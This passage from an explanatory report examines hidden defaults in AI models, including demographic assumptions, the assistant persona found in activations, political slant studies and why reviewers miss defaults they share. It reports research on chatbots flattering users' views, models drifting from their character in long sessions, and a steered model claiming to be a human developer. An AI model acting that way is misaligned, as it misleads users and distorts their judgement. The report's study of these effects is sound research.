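Later experiments tested parts of this profile in other ways. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five older models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to invent a person to match each set. GPT-4o made 99 percent of these people White and 85 percent agnostic. Gender varied between models, with women making up 91 percent of GPT-3.5's people and 26 percent of GPT-4o's. These counts are more direct evidence than distances between texts, but the prompt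 required the model to state a race, so the result does not show that the model assumes one when it can leave race out.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models' ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive texts were with those of 971 human annotators. The models were not told whose point of view to take. For each text, the study measured how much of a model's probability would have to move along the five-point scale, and how far, to reproduce a group's ratings. On average, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Before instruction tuning, reproducing Black annotators' ratings required moving over a third of the probability one step further than reproducing White annotators' ratings did. This gap was about half as large in tuned models. The models matched men's and women's ratings equally well.

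The model's agreement with White annotators means that a White reviewer would, on average, find slightly less to dispute in its ratings, though it doesn't mean that the model pictures a White rater. Naming a group in the prompt did not reliably correct the ratings, because it tended to move them away from those of minority annotators.

The evidence for a White default is stronger than the evidence for a general male default. Male characters dominate the animal stories and many of the scenes, but broader tests of gender show mixed results or no default.

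### The assistant's own character

Users rarely specify who should answer them. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist that developers never fully defined the assistant. On this view, the assistant is a fictional character with gaps, which the model fills with patterns from its training.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character inside three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. As a model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. That made 1,200 answers per role. A separate model helped them discard answers that were out of character, and they averaged the activations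 over the rest to get vectors for the roles. Answers to the same questions without a role gave a vector for the default assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

v = (average for the default assistant) − (average over the roles)

This definition guarantees that the default assistant lies towards one end of the axis. In a more informative analysis, the researchers left the default assistant out and used the roles alone to find the direction along which they differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The researchers then placed the default assistant on this line and found it only about 3 percent of the way in from the professional end. On the next nine dimensions, it lay much nearer the middle.

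So a voice that sounds like nobody in particular is not an average of all the voices the model can produce. But how extreme it looks depends on the list of roles, which the researchers developed with Claude Sonnet 4. If the list had fewer roles like ghost and more like accountant, the assistant would stand out less.

The default voice also differed a little between models. The traits closest to it included "calm" and "methodical" in Gemma, "pensive" and "educational" in Qwen, and "patient" and "diplomatic" in Llama. These are mostly professional virtues, which may be why readers easily take the voice for plain good writing. Besides tone, the character can include habits such as agreeing with the user.

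To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of v to the activations while the models wrote. Pushing towards the assistant end made models less likely to adopt harmful roles, while pushing the other way made them take other roles more literally. Qwen, playing a debugger, normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When pushed away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

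Lu and colleagues also applied the axis to base models, which have had no assistant training, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". When they pushed the models towards the assistant end, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Completions of "I would describe myself as" mentioned traits such as friendliness and kindness more often. The assistant's character seems to draw on kinds of helpful people already in the training text, and those people have an outlook as well as a tone. The experiment did not test whether users notice that outlook.

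Models also don't always keep their default character. In conversations of up to 15 turns, the three models stayed close to it while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when a simulated user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. But *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 newer models through much longer coding sessions and found that some of them drifted substantially. A reviewer who sees only short exchanges may be judging a different character from the one a user encounters after several hours.

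There may also be more than one useful way to draw such an axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but uses it only as a measuring scale, without assuming that it is the only direction for the assistant.

### The same assistant in other languages

Lu and colleagues worked in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the extraction in 31 languages, mainly with Qwen 3, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. They compared each language's axis with the English one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

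Measurement noise explains little of this. Two English runs had a similarity of 0.969 to each other, and two Swahili runs had 0.886. If English and Swahili shared an underlying direction, noise of that size would lower their similarity only to about 0.93, the square root of 0.969 × 0.886. Translation errors could account for some of the gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no native speakers checked them.

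Similarity was generally higher for languages with more text on the web. Chinese was an exception, at 0.621, even though it has a lot of web text and Qwen's developer is Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may have an additional rule-following side, linked to how Qwen handles politically sensitive subjects, but they did not test this.

These numbers show that a developer can't assume Swahili speakers meet the same character it checked in English, but they don't show how the two differ. Two axes can point in different directions without one assistant sounding colder or more formal than the other, so Swahili speakers would have to read the answers to find out whether one does.

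## Do assistants lean politically, and who notices?

Americans who read assistants' answers on contested political issues mostly see them as leaning left, and so do many Democrats. So people can notice a skew that favours their own side, at least when researchers ask them to look for one and show them two answers side by side. The skew seems harder to notice in a single answer. In another large experiment, people who read one answer at a time judged an answer that argued only for their own side to be about as fair as one that covered both.

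### A slant that both parties saw

In May 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth College and Stanford University, published the largest study of how Americans perceive assistants' political answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements of the answers. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, respondents compared answers head to head without knowing which model wrote them, so a company's reputation can't account for the bias they perceived. In *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer told Fox Business that respondents judged whether one answer, both or neither was biased, and then in which direction.

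*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The perceived slant was strongest for OpenAI, four times that of Google. Chance could explain the small overall departures from neutral for Google and DeepSeek, so the counts of seven and eight companies must include some very slight leans.

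Individual models differed just as much. On a scale where zero means no slant, OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and respondents saw it as favouring Democrats on 27 topics and neither party on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and respondents saw it as neutral on 21 topics, favouring Democrats on six and Republicans on three.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Respondents saw that answer as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for each side and noted that the states disagree. Readers can see what the Alibaba answer omits by comparing it with Google's, but without that comparison they have to think of the missing arguments themselves.

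Republicans saw a larger slant than Democrats did, both in the original study and when the researchers repeated it with models released by late summer 2025. In Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did in each of five major models, while Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five. People who share a slant therefore seem to see it as smaller, but they can still notice it. The gap doesn't show which party judged more accurately, because Republicans may have overestimated the slant, Democrats may have underestimated it, or both.

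These results count against the simple claim that people can't notice a skew they share, but politics is an easy case. Americans have everyday names for both sides, but not for many of the defaults in earlier sections, such as an assistant's habit of sounding like a consultant. The researchers also told people what to look for, which ordinary feedback doesn't do. As the three researchers pointed out to Fox Business, a user's "like" doesn't show whether slant influenced it.

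### Equal approval as a baseline

Westwood and colleagues let each respondent decide what counted as unslanted. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a more explicit baseline in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They define a neutral answer as one with "maximum equal approval", meaning that people on opposing sides approve of it equally and as much as possible. To test this definition, they collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 Americans in a dataset named PARETO.

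The study covered 20 issues on which views depend on values, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage, and used 200 questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to heated. Five models wrote default answers of about 150 words: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side one paragraph of equal length. Each participant stated a position on four issues, read one answer on each, and rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response".

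To find the answer with maximum equal approval, the researchers first convert each rating to a number, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", in steps of 0.25. They average these numbers separately for the people on each side of the issue, which gives every answer two scores, s₁ and s₂. Then they discard any answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other one scores at least as high with both sides and higher with one. The answers that survive form the Pareto frontier, where no available alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From these they pick the answer with the smallest gap,

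|s₁ − s₂|

The published averages across all 20 issues show how this works. The gaps come from unrounded scores.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | No |
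| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 | No |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | Yes |

The balanced answer wins. Grok's default has an equally small gap, but both sides like it less than the balanced answer, so the rule eliminates it before comparing gaps. Without this elimination, an answer that everyone disliked equally would count as perfectly neutral. Stray and colleagues apply the rule to each issue separately, and the balanced answer won on 12 of the 20. No other answer won on more than three.

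GPT's gap of 0.12 is about half a step on the five-point scale. The difference is real but moderate, since both sides' average was above the midpoint. The leans also varied by issue, which the averages don't show. Grok's default leaned liberal on abortion and universal basic income but conservative on deportation and taxing the wealthy, and these largely cancelled out. On school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most of the models' defaults did better with the conservative side.

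Approval measures trust, and people can approve of something false. Stray and colleagues limit this problem by asking about policy, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, rather than fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would lower an inaccurate answer's score, but they leave testing this to later experiments. Their baseline also depends on who counts as a side, which is harder to decide in a country with six large parties than in the United States.

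### When an answer takes the reader's side

Participants in PARETO also rated the statement "This AI response is fair", which produced the result most relevant to shared defaults. They rated an answer that argued only for their own side about as fair as the balanced answer, with an average score at most 2 percent lower.

The one-sided answers took sides openly. The researchers had told GPT-5.4 to state each side's arguments as facts, without attributing them to supporters. One answer began with the claim that ending birthright citizenship "does not create a permanent underclass". If readers had judged fairness by whether an answer covered both sides, these answers should have scored far below the balanced ones.

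Readers may have noticed the one-sidedness without thinking it unfair. By an AI model's count, their written comments on answers they liked praised the balance of 66 percent of the balanced answers but only 14 percent of the one-sided ones. Someone who thinks the other side is plainly wrong can reasonably call an answer fair for leaving it out. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

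Readers strongly disliked only 4 percent of the balanced answers, but 45 percent of the comments on balanced answers they disliked complained of one-sidedness. This fits the "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

A survey's wording can also hide this kind of skew. PARETO's only statement about bias was "This AI response is biased against my view". An answer biased towards the reader's view does well on that item, so a developer who relied on it would count that answer as unbiased.

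The approval scores show how this could affect training. Suppose a developer favours whichever answer gets the higher average approval from a group of raters, and a share *p* of them take the liberal side. The liberal answer then scores

0.75*p* + 0.47(1 − *p*)

and the balanced answer scores

0.69*p* + 0.68(1 − *p*).

The liberal answer overtakes the balanced one when *p* exceeds about 78 percent, and the threshold is the same for the conservative answer among conservatives. GPT's default, which leans less, overtakes the balanced answer at about 73 percent. If the raters resembled the study's participants, a moderately mixed group would favour the balanced answer, while a very lopsided group would favour its own side's answer and still consider it fair.

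*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments where 3,285 people talked to chatbots about topics such as gun control and abortion. The researchers told some chatbots to affirm the person's views and others to challenge them. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had been told to lean one way.

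*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a third experiment that separated facts from flattery by having some chatbots supply facts while others simply validated or disagreed with the person. One-sided facts did the most to make opinions more extreme and certain, while validation did the most to make the conversation enjoyable. A reviewer watching for flattery could therefore still accept a one-sided selection of facts.

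People seem to know when a chatbot agrees with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants correctly reported whether their chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with their views. They were less accurate about disagreement, perhaps because the chatbots disagreed politely. Together, these separate experiments suggest that people often recognise agreement but don't see it as bias.

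*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a similar pattern outside politics. Participants described a flattering AI as objective or unbiased in 7 percent of their written reflections and a non-flattering one in 8 percent. This is weaker evidence because it counts only people who mentioned objectivity unprompted.

In Hall's essay, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers without a slant, which seems to contradict all this. But if people judge slant by their own perception, they may count an answer that subtly favors their view as unslanted. They can then sincerely prefer neutral answers while also preferring some that only look neutral to them.

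### Why political quizzes are a weak guide

Many studies of political bias give a model a quiz designed for people. The best-known quiz, the Political Compass, has respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral" and plots the result on an economic axis and a social axis. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models this quiz and two others, ten times each. On the Political Compass, nearly all the models scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian. Repeating a quiz barely changed a model's score.

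Consistent scores can still measure the wrong thing. The Political Compass labels the ends of its social axis "libertarian" and "authoritarian", so scores on that axis should track another quiz's scale of state authority, but the correlation was only 0.05. The social axis did track the other quiz's scale of cultural progressivism, with a correlation of −0.64, so it mostly measured how traditional the models' answers were. Even the two quizzes' economic scales had a correlation of only 0.55.

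Small changes in wording can also change the answers. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, cite three independent studies of this and give the example that a model may answer differently when the question reads "disagree or agree" instead of "agree or disagree". Sakhawat and colleagues repeated one fixed wording ten times, which wouldn't reveal this problem.

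The larger difficulty is that a quiz makes the model choose a position, whereas a user who asks about gun control usually gets several paragraphs, which can present both sides, favour one or decline to choose. Sakhawat and colleagues also instructed the models not to refuse or hedge, which assistants often do. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, raises the same concern about restricted answers and adds that the quizzes may be badly calibrated. As one alternative, he compares a model's free text with the language of Republican and Democratic members of Congress.

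A score of zero on a political quiz may not be neutral, because it marks the centre of the statements the quiz's designers chose. Nobody has shown that people on both the left and the right would accept an assistant that scored there.

Quizzes are still useful because a forced choice can expose a preference that balanced prose hides. An assistant might always describe both sides fairly yet pick the left-wing policy every time someone asks it to choose, which would matter if people delegated decisions to it. Quizzes can also track change, as in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, which tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

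### Newer models and a disputed test

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* tested newer models with open-ended questions and reported a much stronger lean. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers. Grok and Arya, a chatbot sold as a conservative alternative, also leaned left more often than not.

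The *Post* had limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room to present both sides. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on two of the models and removed the restrictions one by one. The figures show the percentage of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
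| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No added instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No added instructions, lopsided questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row keeps only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes questions such as whether America should conquer new territory for its resources, because answering no doesn't contradict most Republicans. Removing such questions is sensible, but this last drop occurs because the test changed, so it doesn't show that the model answers any given question more evenly.

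One of the *Post*'s instructions, "Do not give the essay a title", appeared to make answers more one-sided, possibly because the word "essay" suggests arguing for a position. The effect was within the margin of error, but it illustrates how an instruction with no political content might shift a political score.

An answer can also cover both sides without treating them equally. On the remaining questions, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5 percent of Claude's. The post used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to score the answers, and these come from the same two companies as the models being tested. Its author checked samples by hand and agreed with nearly all the scores.

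So the *Post*'s headline figure greatly overstates how often GPT-5.5 leaves out conservative arguments when a user asks an ordinary question, but a milder lean remains. That lean is harder to notice than a missing side, because a reader who finds both sides in an answer may not ask whether one got the better evidence or the last word.

### Parties outside the United States

A left–right scale based on American parties doesn't transfer easily to countries with many parties. Lerner and Yvon avoid the problem by measuring how well models predict texts from different parties. They tested ten open models on manifestos, parliamentary speeches and other political texts in 37 languages.

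A language model assigns a probability to each token, meaning a word or part of a word, given the text before it. From the probability P(*t*) of a whole text *t* with *L* tokens, they calculate its perplexity:

PPL(*t*) = 2^(−log₂ P(*t*) / *L*)

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lerner and Yvon's baseline is that a fair model should find every party's texts equally predictable.

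The study compared party families across countries by measuring predictability per character and ranking five families in each of ten languages. The most predictable family got 4 points and the least predictable got 0, so equal treatment would give every family an average of 2. Social democrats averaged between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalist and radical-right parties between 0.4 and 0.8. Conservatives also scored above 2, at 2.4 to 3.1, while liberal parties and those further left mostly scored at or below 2. The models favoured large mainstream traditions over the radical right, which is different from favouring the left as a whole.

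This pattern was already present before post-training. Across parties in the European Parliament, the perplexities of base models and their tuned versions correlated at 0.99. However, tuning considerably strengthened American defaults.

Perplexity doesn't measure what an assistant recommends. A party's texts may be hard to predict because the party is new or uses unusual phrases, and a model can predict an argument easily without endorsing it. But the models also tended to produce worse translations of speeches by parties whose texts were harder to predict, and a voter who read one might blame the speaker for the awkward wording.

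Earlier tests of advice agree more closely with the American studies. Lerner and Yvon cite work from 2023 in which ChatGPT's answers to German and Dutch voting-advice questionnaires matched the programmes of socialist and green parties. That evidence is old and has the same weaknesses as other questionnaire evidence.

### The American neutrality order

President Trump signed an executive order on political bias in AI, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort a model's output. The order applies to federal agencies and affects AI companies through their government contracts.

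Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to give accurate answers and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas" (Axios, *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, 2025).

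The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* on 11 December 2025. These instructions turn the order into purchasing rules. Companies that want government contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias*.

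New contracts must require compliance. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the order, if a company breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and may charge the company the cost of shutting the model down. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) gave the department's contracting staff instructions for carrying out the OMB memo.

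The neutrality principle mainly targets deliberate bias. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* describes a ban on intentionally encoding political judgements, with an exception for output a user explicitly asks for. A default that developers never noticed is not intentional, so a company could comply with the ban and still sell a model that most Americans see as slanted.

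The disclosure requirement could reveal such defaults, but the results will depend heavily on the test. A company could report that 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers give only left-leaning arguments, or that 15.8 percent do, depending on which questions it asks and how much it lets the model write.

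## Why would people miss a default they share?

A reader who rates a one-sided political answer as fair may not have noticed what it leaves out, or may have noticed and thought the omission reasonable. Psychologists have studied both kinds of failure for decades. Some of their explanations predict that nearly everyone will miss a default, whatever they believe, while others predict that people will miss the defaults they share and catch the ones they don't. If the first group of explanations is right, a developer gains little by recruiting reviewers with different views and has to change the reviewing task instead.

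### Noticing what isn't there

Many defaults show up as an absence, such as a set of stories with no female CEO. Animals and people learn more easily from something present than from something missing, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) traces it to a 1969 experiment by Jenkins and Sainsbury, in which pigeons learned faster when an added feature signalled a reward than when its absence did. In 1980, Newman and colleagues showed people cards with four symbols, asked them to guess whether each card was "good", and told them after each guess whether they were right. People needed 17.8 cards on average to learn that a triangle made a card good, but 62.9 to learn that its absence did.

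Other researchers have replicated the effect in people, but it isn't always that large. Richardson and Massel (1982) gave the same people both kinds of problem, and the gap was 39 trials against 59. Rassin gave 82 students ten puzzles, and they solved an average of 2.93 of the five that depended on a symbol's presence and 2.52 of the five that depended on its absence. About 40 percent of the students showed the effect, 40 percent showed no difference, and 20 percent did better with absences. When another group took the test twice, five weeks apart, their scores correlated at only 0.34, so a developer couldn't rely on such a test to pick reviewers who spot gaps well.

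A recent experiment is much closer to reading AI answers. *Minority Absence* (Wright, 2026) describes how researchers gave people an article about strokes that quoted six neurosurgeons, all men, and afterwards asked whether any of the experts were women. Only 17 percent had noticed that there were none. When one of the six was a woman, around 40 percent noticed her. Women overlooked the absence as often as men did. Some of these failures to notice are ordinary forgetting, since most readers also missed the one woman when she was included.

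Absence is hard to judge partly because it requires a comparison. Mazor, in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that people can conclude something is absent only when they know they would have noticed it if it were there. *Making Absence Visible* (2026) adds that they need a reference for what is typical. A product review that never mentions price looks incomplete only to someone who expects a price. People who share a default could therefore miss the same omissions. A reader who expects six male neurosurgeons, for example, has no reference that would make the article look odd.

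Warnings seem to help people notice what is missing. *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence* (2014) found that people did better after researchers told them that the solution might lie in something missing. Including the question "Who or what is missing?" on a rating form might help reviewers notice defaults that they would miss if asked only for general feedback.

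People also tend to overestimate the share of rare items in a group, such as a few blue marbles among many red ones. *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals* (Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues, 2022) disputes an earlier claim that the error grows when the rare items are faces from an ethnic minority, but agrees that the basic error exists. If the error carries over to reading, someone who reads 1,000 stories about CEOs, 30 of them about women, will think there were more than 30, and the skew will look milder than it is.

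### Looking for something else

People can also miss what is in plain view while they concentrate on another task, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris (1999), viewers counted the passes in a basketball video, and about half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into one set. Twenty missed it, although eye tracking showed that most of the 20 had looked straight at it.

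*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five radiology studies of inattentional blindness, some of which used medically important findings, such as a large breast mass, rather than something harmless like a gorilla. Experience doesn't necessarily protect people either. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) embedded a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts missed the large version more often than novices. They interpret this as a sign of skill, because experts learn to filter out what is irrelevant to the match. A practised rater who scores answers for accuracy and helpfulness might likewise learn to filter out everything else.

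The gorilla experiments are an imperfect comparison for defaults, because a gorilla in a lung scan is very unexpected, whereas a male CEO is what many readers expect. The experiments don't test whether people miss expected things even more readily, though that seems reasonable. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. Researchers could adapt this method by asking raters to review AI answers, with a default planted in place of the quotation.

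### When a problem is rare or common

People tend to miss a larger share of problems when the problems are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search simulated luggage for tools. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 percent when only one bag in a hundred did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect in medical practice when they added mammograms showing cancer to radiologists' normal workload, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of those cancers, compared with 12 percent when about half the images in a set showed cancer.

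Rarity explains missed errors better than missed defaults. A default that appears in 97 percent of stories is very common, though reviewers may seldom see one that anyone has identified as a problem.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) is more relevant to common problems. The researchers showed people up to 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. When the share of dots from the blue half fell from 50 to 6 percent, people started to call some purplish dots blue. They did so even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer or offered $10 to the most consistent participants. People also broadened their judgments of which faces were threatening and which research proposals were unethical when these became rarer.

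In one of the seven studies, the researchers made blue dots more common instead, and people became less willing to call an in-between dot blue. By analogy, a reviewer who reads slanted answers all day would object only to more strongly slanted ones. That analogy rests on a study of 22 students judging the color of dots. The first six studies had between 21 and 91 participants each, and FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry in an open-research network's list of studies to replicate, calls for new data.

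In the experiments, rarity made people report fewer tools in luggage but more blue dots. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback explains the difference. People who learned after each judgement whether they were right became more reluctant to report rare targets, while people who received no feedback became more willing. Reviewers of AI answers usually can't find out whether they were right about a skew, so they probably behave more like the people judging dots.

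### Taking one's own view as the standard

Unlike the explanations so far, the false consensus effect depends on what the reviewer believes. Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that about 62 percent of other students would agree too, while those who refused estimated about 33 percent. Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that your own choice is some evidence about other people's. But Krueger and Clement (1994) found that people gave their own answer too much weight even when they had information about others. The basic effect is among the more reliable in social psychology. Many Labs 2, which repeated 28 findings with samples from more than 30 countries, reproduced both false consensus scenarios it tried.

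Someone who overestimates agreement in this way could notice that an assistant assumed the United States, or a husband and wife, and still approve the answer because they believe nearly every user would have meant the same.

The hostile media effect also concerns perception. In 1982, militiamen killed civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, and commentators argued over how much responsibility Israel bore. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of network news about the killings. The students rated the coverage on a scale from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour), with 5 as fair.

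| | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the coverage | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel they recalled as favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel they recalled as unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers they expected to turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the coverage favoured the other. The references they recalled suggest that the two sides perceived the programmes differently, but this was only part of the disagreement. When Vallone and colleagues controlled for what students thought the programmes contained, the two sides still differed about whether that content was fair. Someone who is sure that one side is almost entirely right can describe a balanced report accurately and still call it biased because it gives weight to both sides.

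The effect depends on strong feelings about the subject. The same researchers had first tried articles about the 1980 presidential election and found no general tendency to see hostile bias, apparently because few participants felt strongly about either candidate. With that qualification, the effect has held up. Krismer's *The Hostile Media Effect*, a meta-analysis that checks for publication bias, describes it as quite robust.

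Seeing hostility in balanced news differs from missing a slant in your own favour. *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions* comes closest to testing the latter, in three online experiments with openly opinionated programmes. Audiences overall saw more bias in these than in ordinary news, but the amount they saw, especially in the host, depended on whether they agreed with the content. This is called the relative hostile media effect, in which both sides may see a slant but disagree about its size. Kaufhold (2024) found in a panel of 1,332 Americans that partisans saw hostility in the other side's content but not in the news outlets themselves, which suggests that hiding an answer's source from reviewers wouldn't remove the effect.

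### A simple model of the reviewer's reference point

A short formula captures how a person's own position could shift the slant they perceive:

perceived slant = *x* − *w* · *r*

Here *x* is the output's position and *r* is the reviewer's position, both measured from the stated baseline. The weight *w*, from 0 to 1, is how much reviewers measure from their own position instead of from the baseline. The formula is an illustration, not an established law, but it makes the argument precise enough to check.

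Suppose political positions run from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). An assistant's answer sits at −2, slightly left of center, while one reviewer is at −6 and another is at +6.

| Weight *w* | Left reviewer sees | Right reviewer sees | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −5 | −2 |
| 1 | +4 | −8 | −2 |

With a weight of 0.5, the left reviewer thinks the answer leans slightly right, and the right reviewer thinks it leans heavily left. Their average is correct because their positions cancel out. A panel made up entirely of reviewers at −6 would rate the answer +1 and accept it as neutral only after the developer had moved it to −3, further from the baseline than before. Adding a thousand more reviewers at −6 would make the panel's estimate more precise without correcting the error. In general, a panel whose average position is *r̄* will see an answer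 as neutral when *x* = *w* · *r̄*.

The model also works for defaults other than politics if we take a reviewer's position to be what that reviewer expects. In the earlier CEO example, the output was 27 points above the baseline of 70 percent men. If a reviewer expects 90 percent, that expectation is 20 points above the baseline. With a weight of 0.5, the skew looks to that reviewer like 27 − (0.5 × 20) = 17 points.

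It also follows that sharing a slant makes it look smaller without hiding it completely. When the output matches the reviewer's position, the perceived slant is (1 − *w*) · *r*, which is zero only if *w* is 1. The Democrats who saw a left-wing slant in AI answers are therefore evidence that *w* is below 1, but not that it is 0. A partisan with a weight of 0.5 would find an answer at their own position and a perfectly balanced one equally far from neutral, much as PARETO's participants rated the two about equally fair.

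Comparing two answers removes the problem, at least in the model. The difference between them is (*x*₁ − *w* · *r*) − (*x*₂ − *w* · *r*) = *x*₁ − *x*₂, so the reviewer's position cancels out. People with opposite views should disagree about whether an answer is slanted but agree about which of two answers leans further left.

The Beirut ratings allow a rough estimate of *w*. Measured from the fair point of 5, the pro-Israeli students were at −2.1 and the pro-Arab students at +1.7, a gap of 3.8 points. If the two groups' own views were at opposite ends of the scale, eight points apart, *w* would be 3.8/8, or about 0.48. If their views were half as far apart, *w* would be 0.95. The real distance is unknown, but the groups were probably not at opposite extremes, since the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22 percent of the responsibility for the killings and the pro-Arab students assigned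 it 57 percent.

The model predicts that people with no position will give a rating of 4.8, midway between the two sides, but the neutral students gave an average of 3.8. Those who said they knew a lot about the conflict did fall about midway. Vallone and colleagues point out that American opinion generally favoured Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have been more pro-Israeli than they realised. If so, a developer can't remove the influence of *r* by choosing reviewers who say they have no opinion.

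### Which group seems to need explaining

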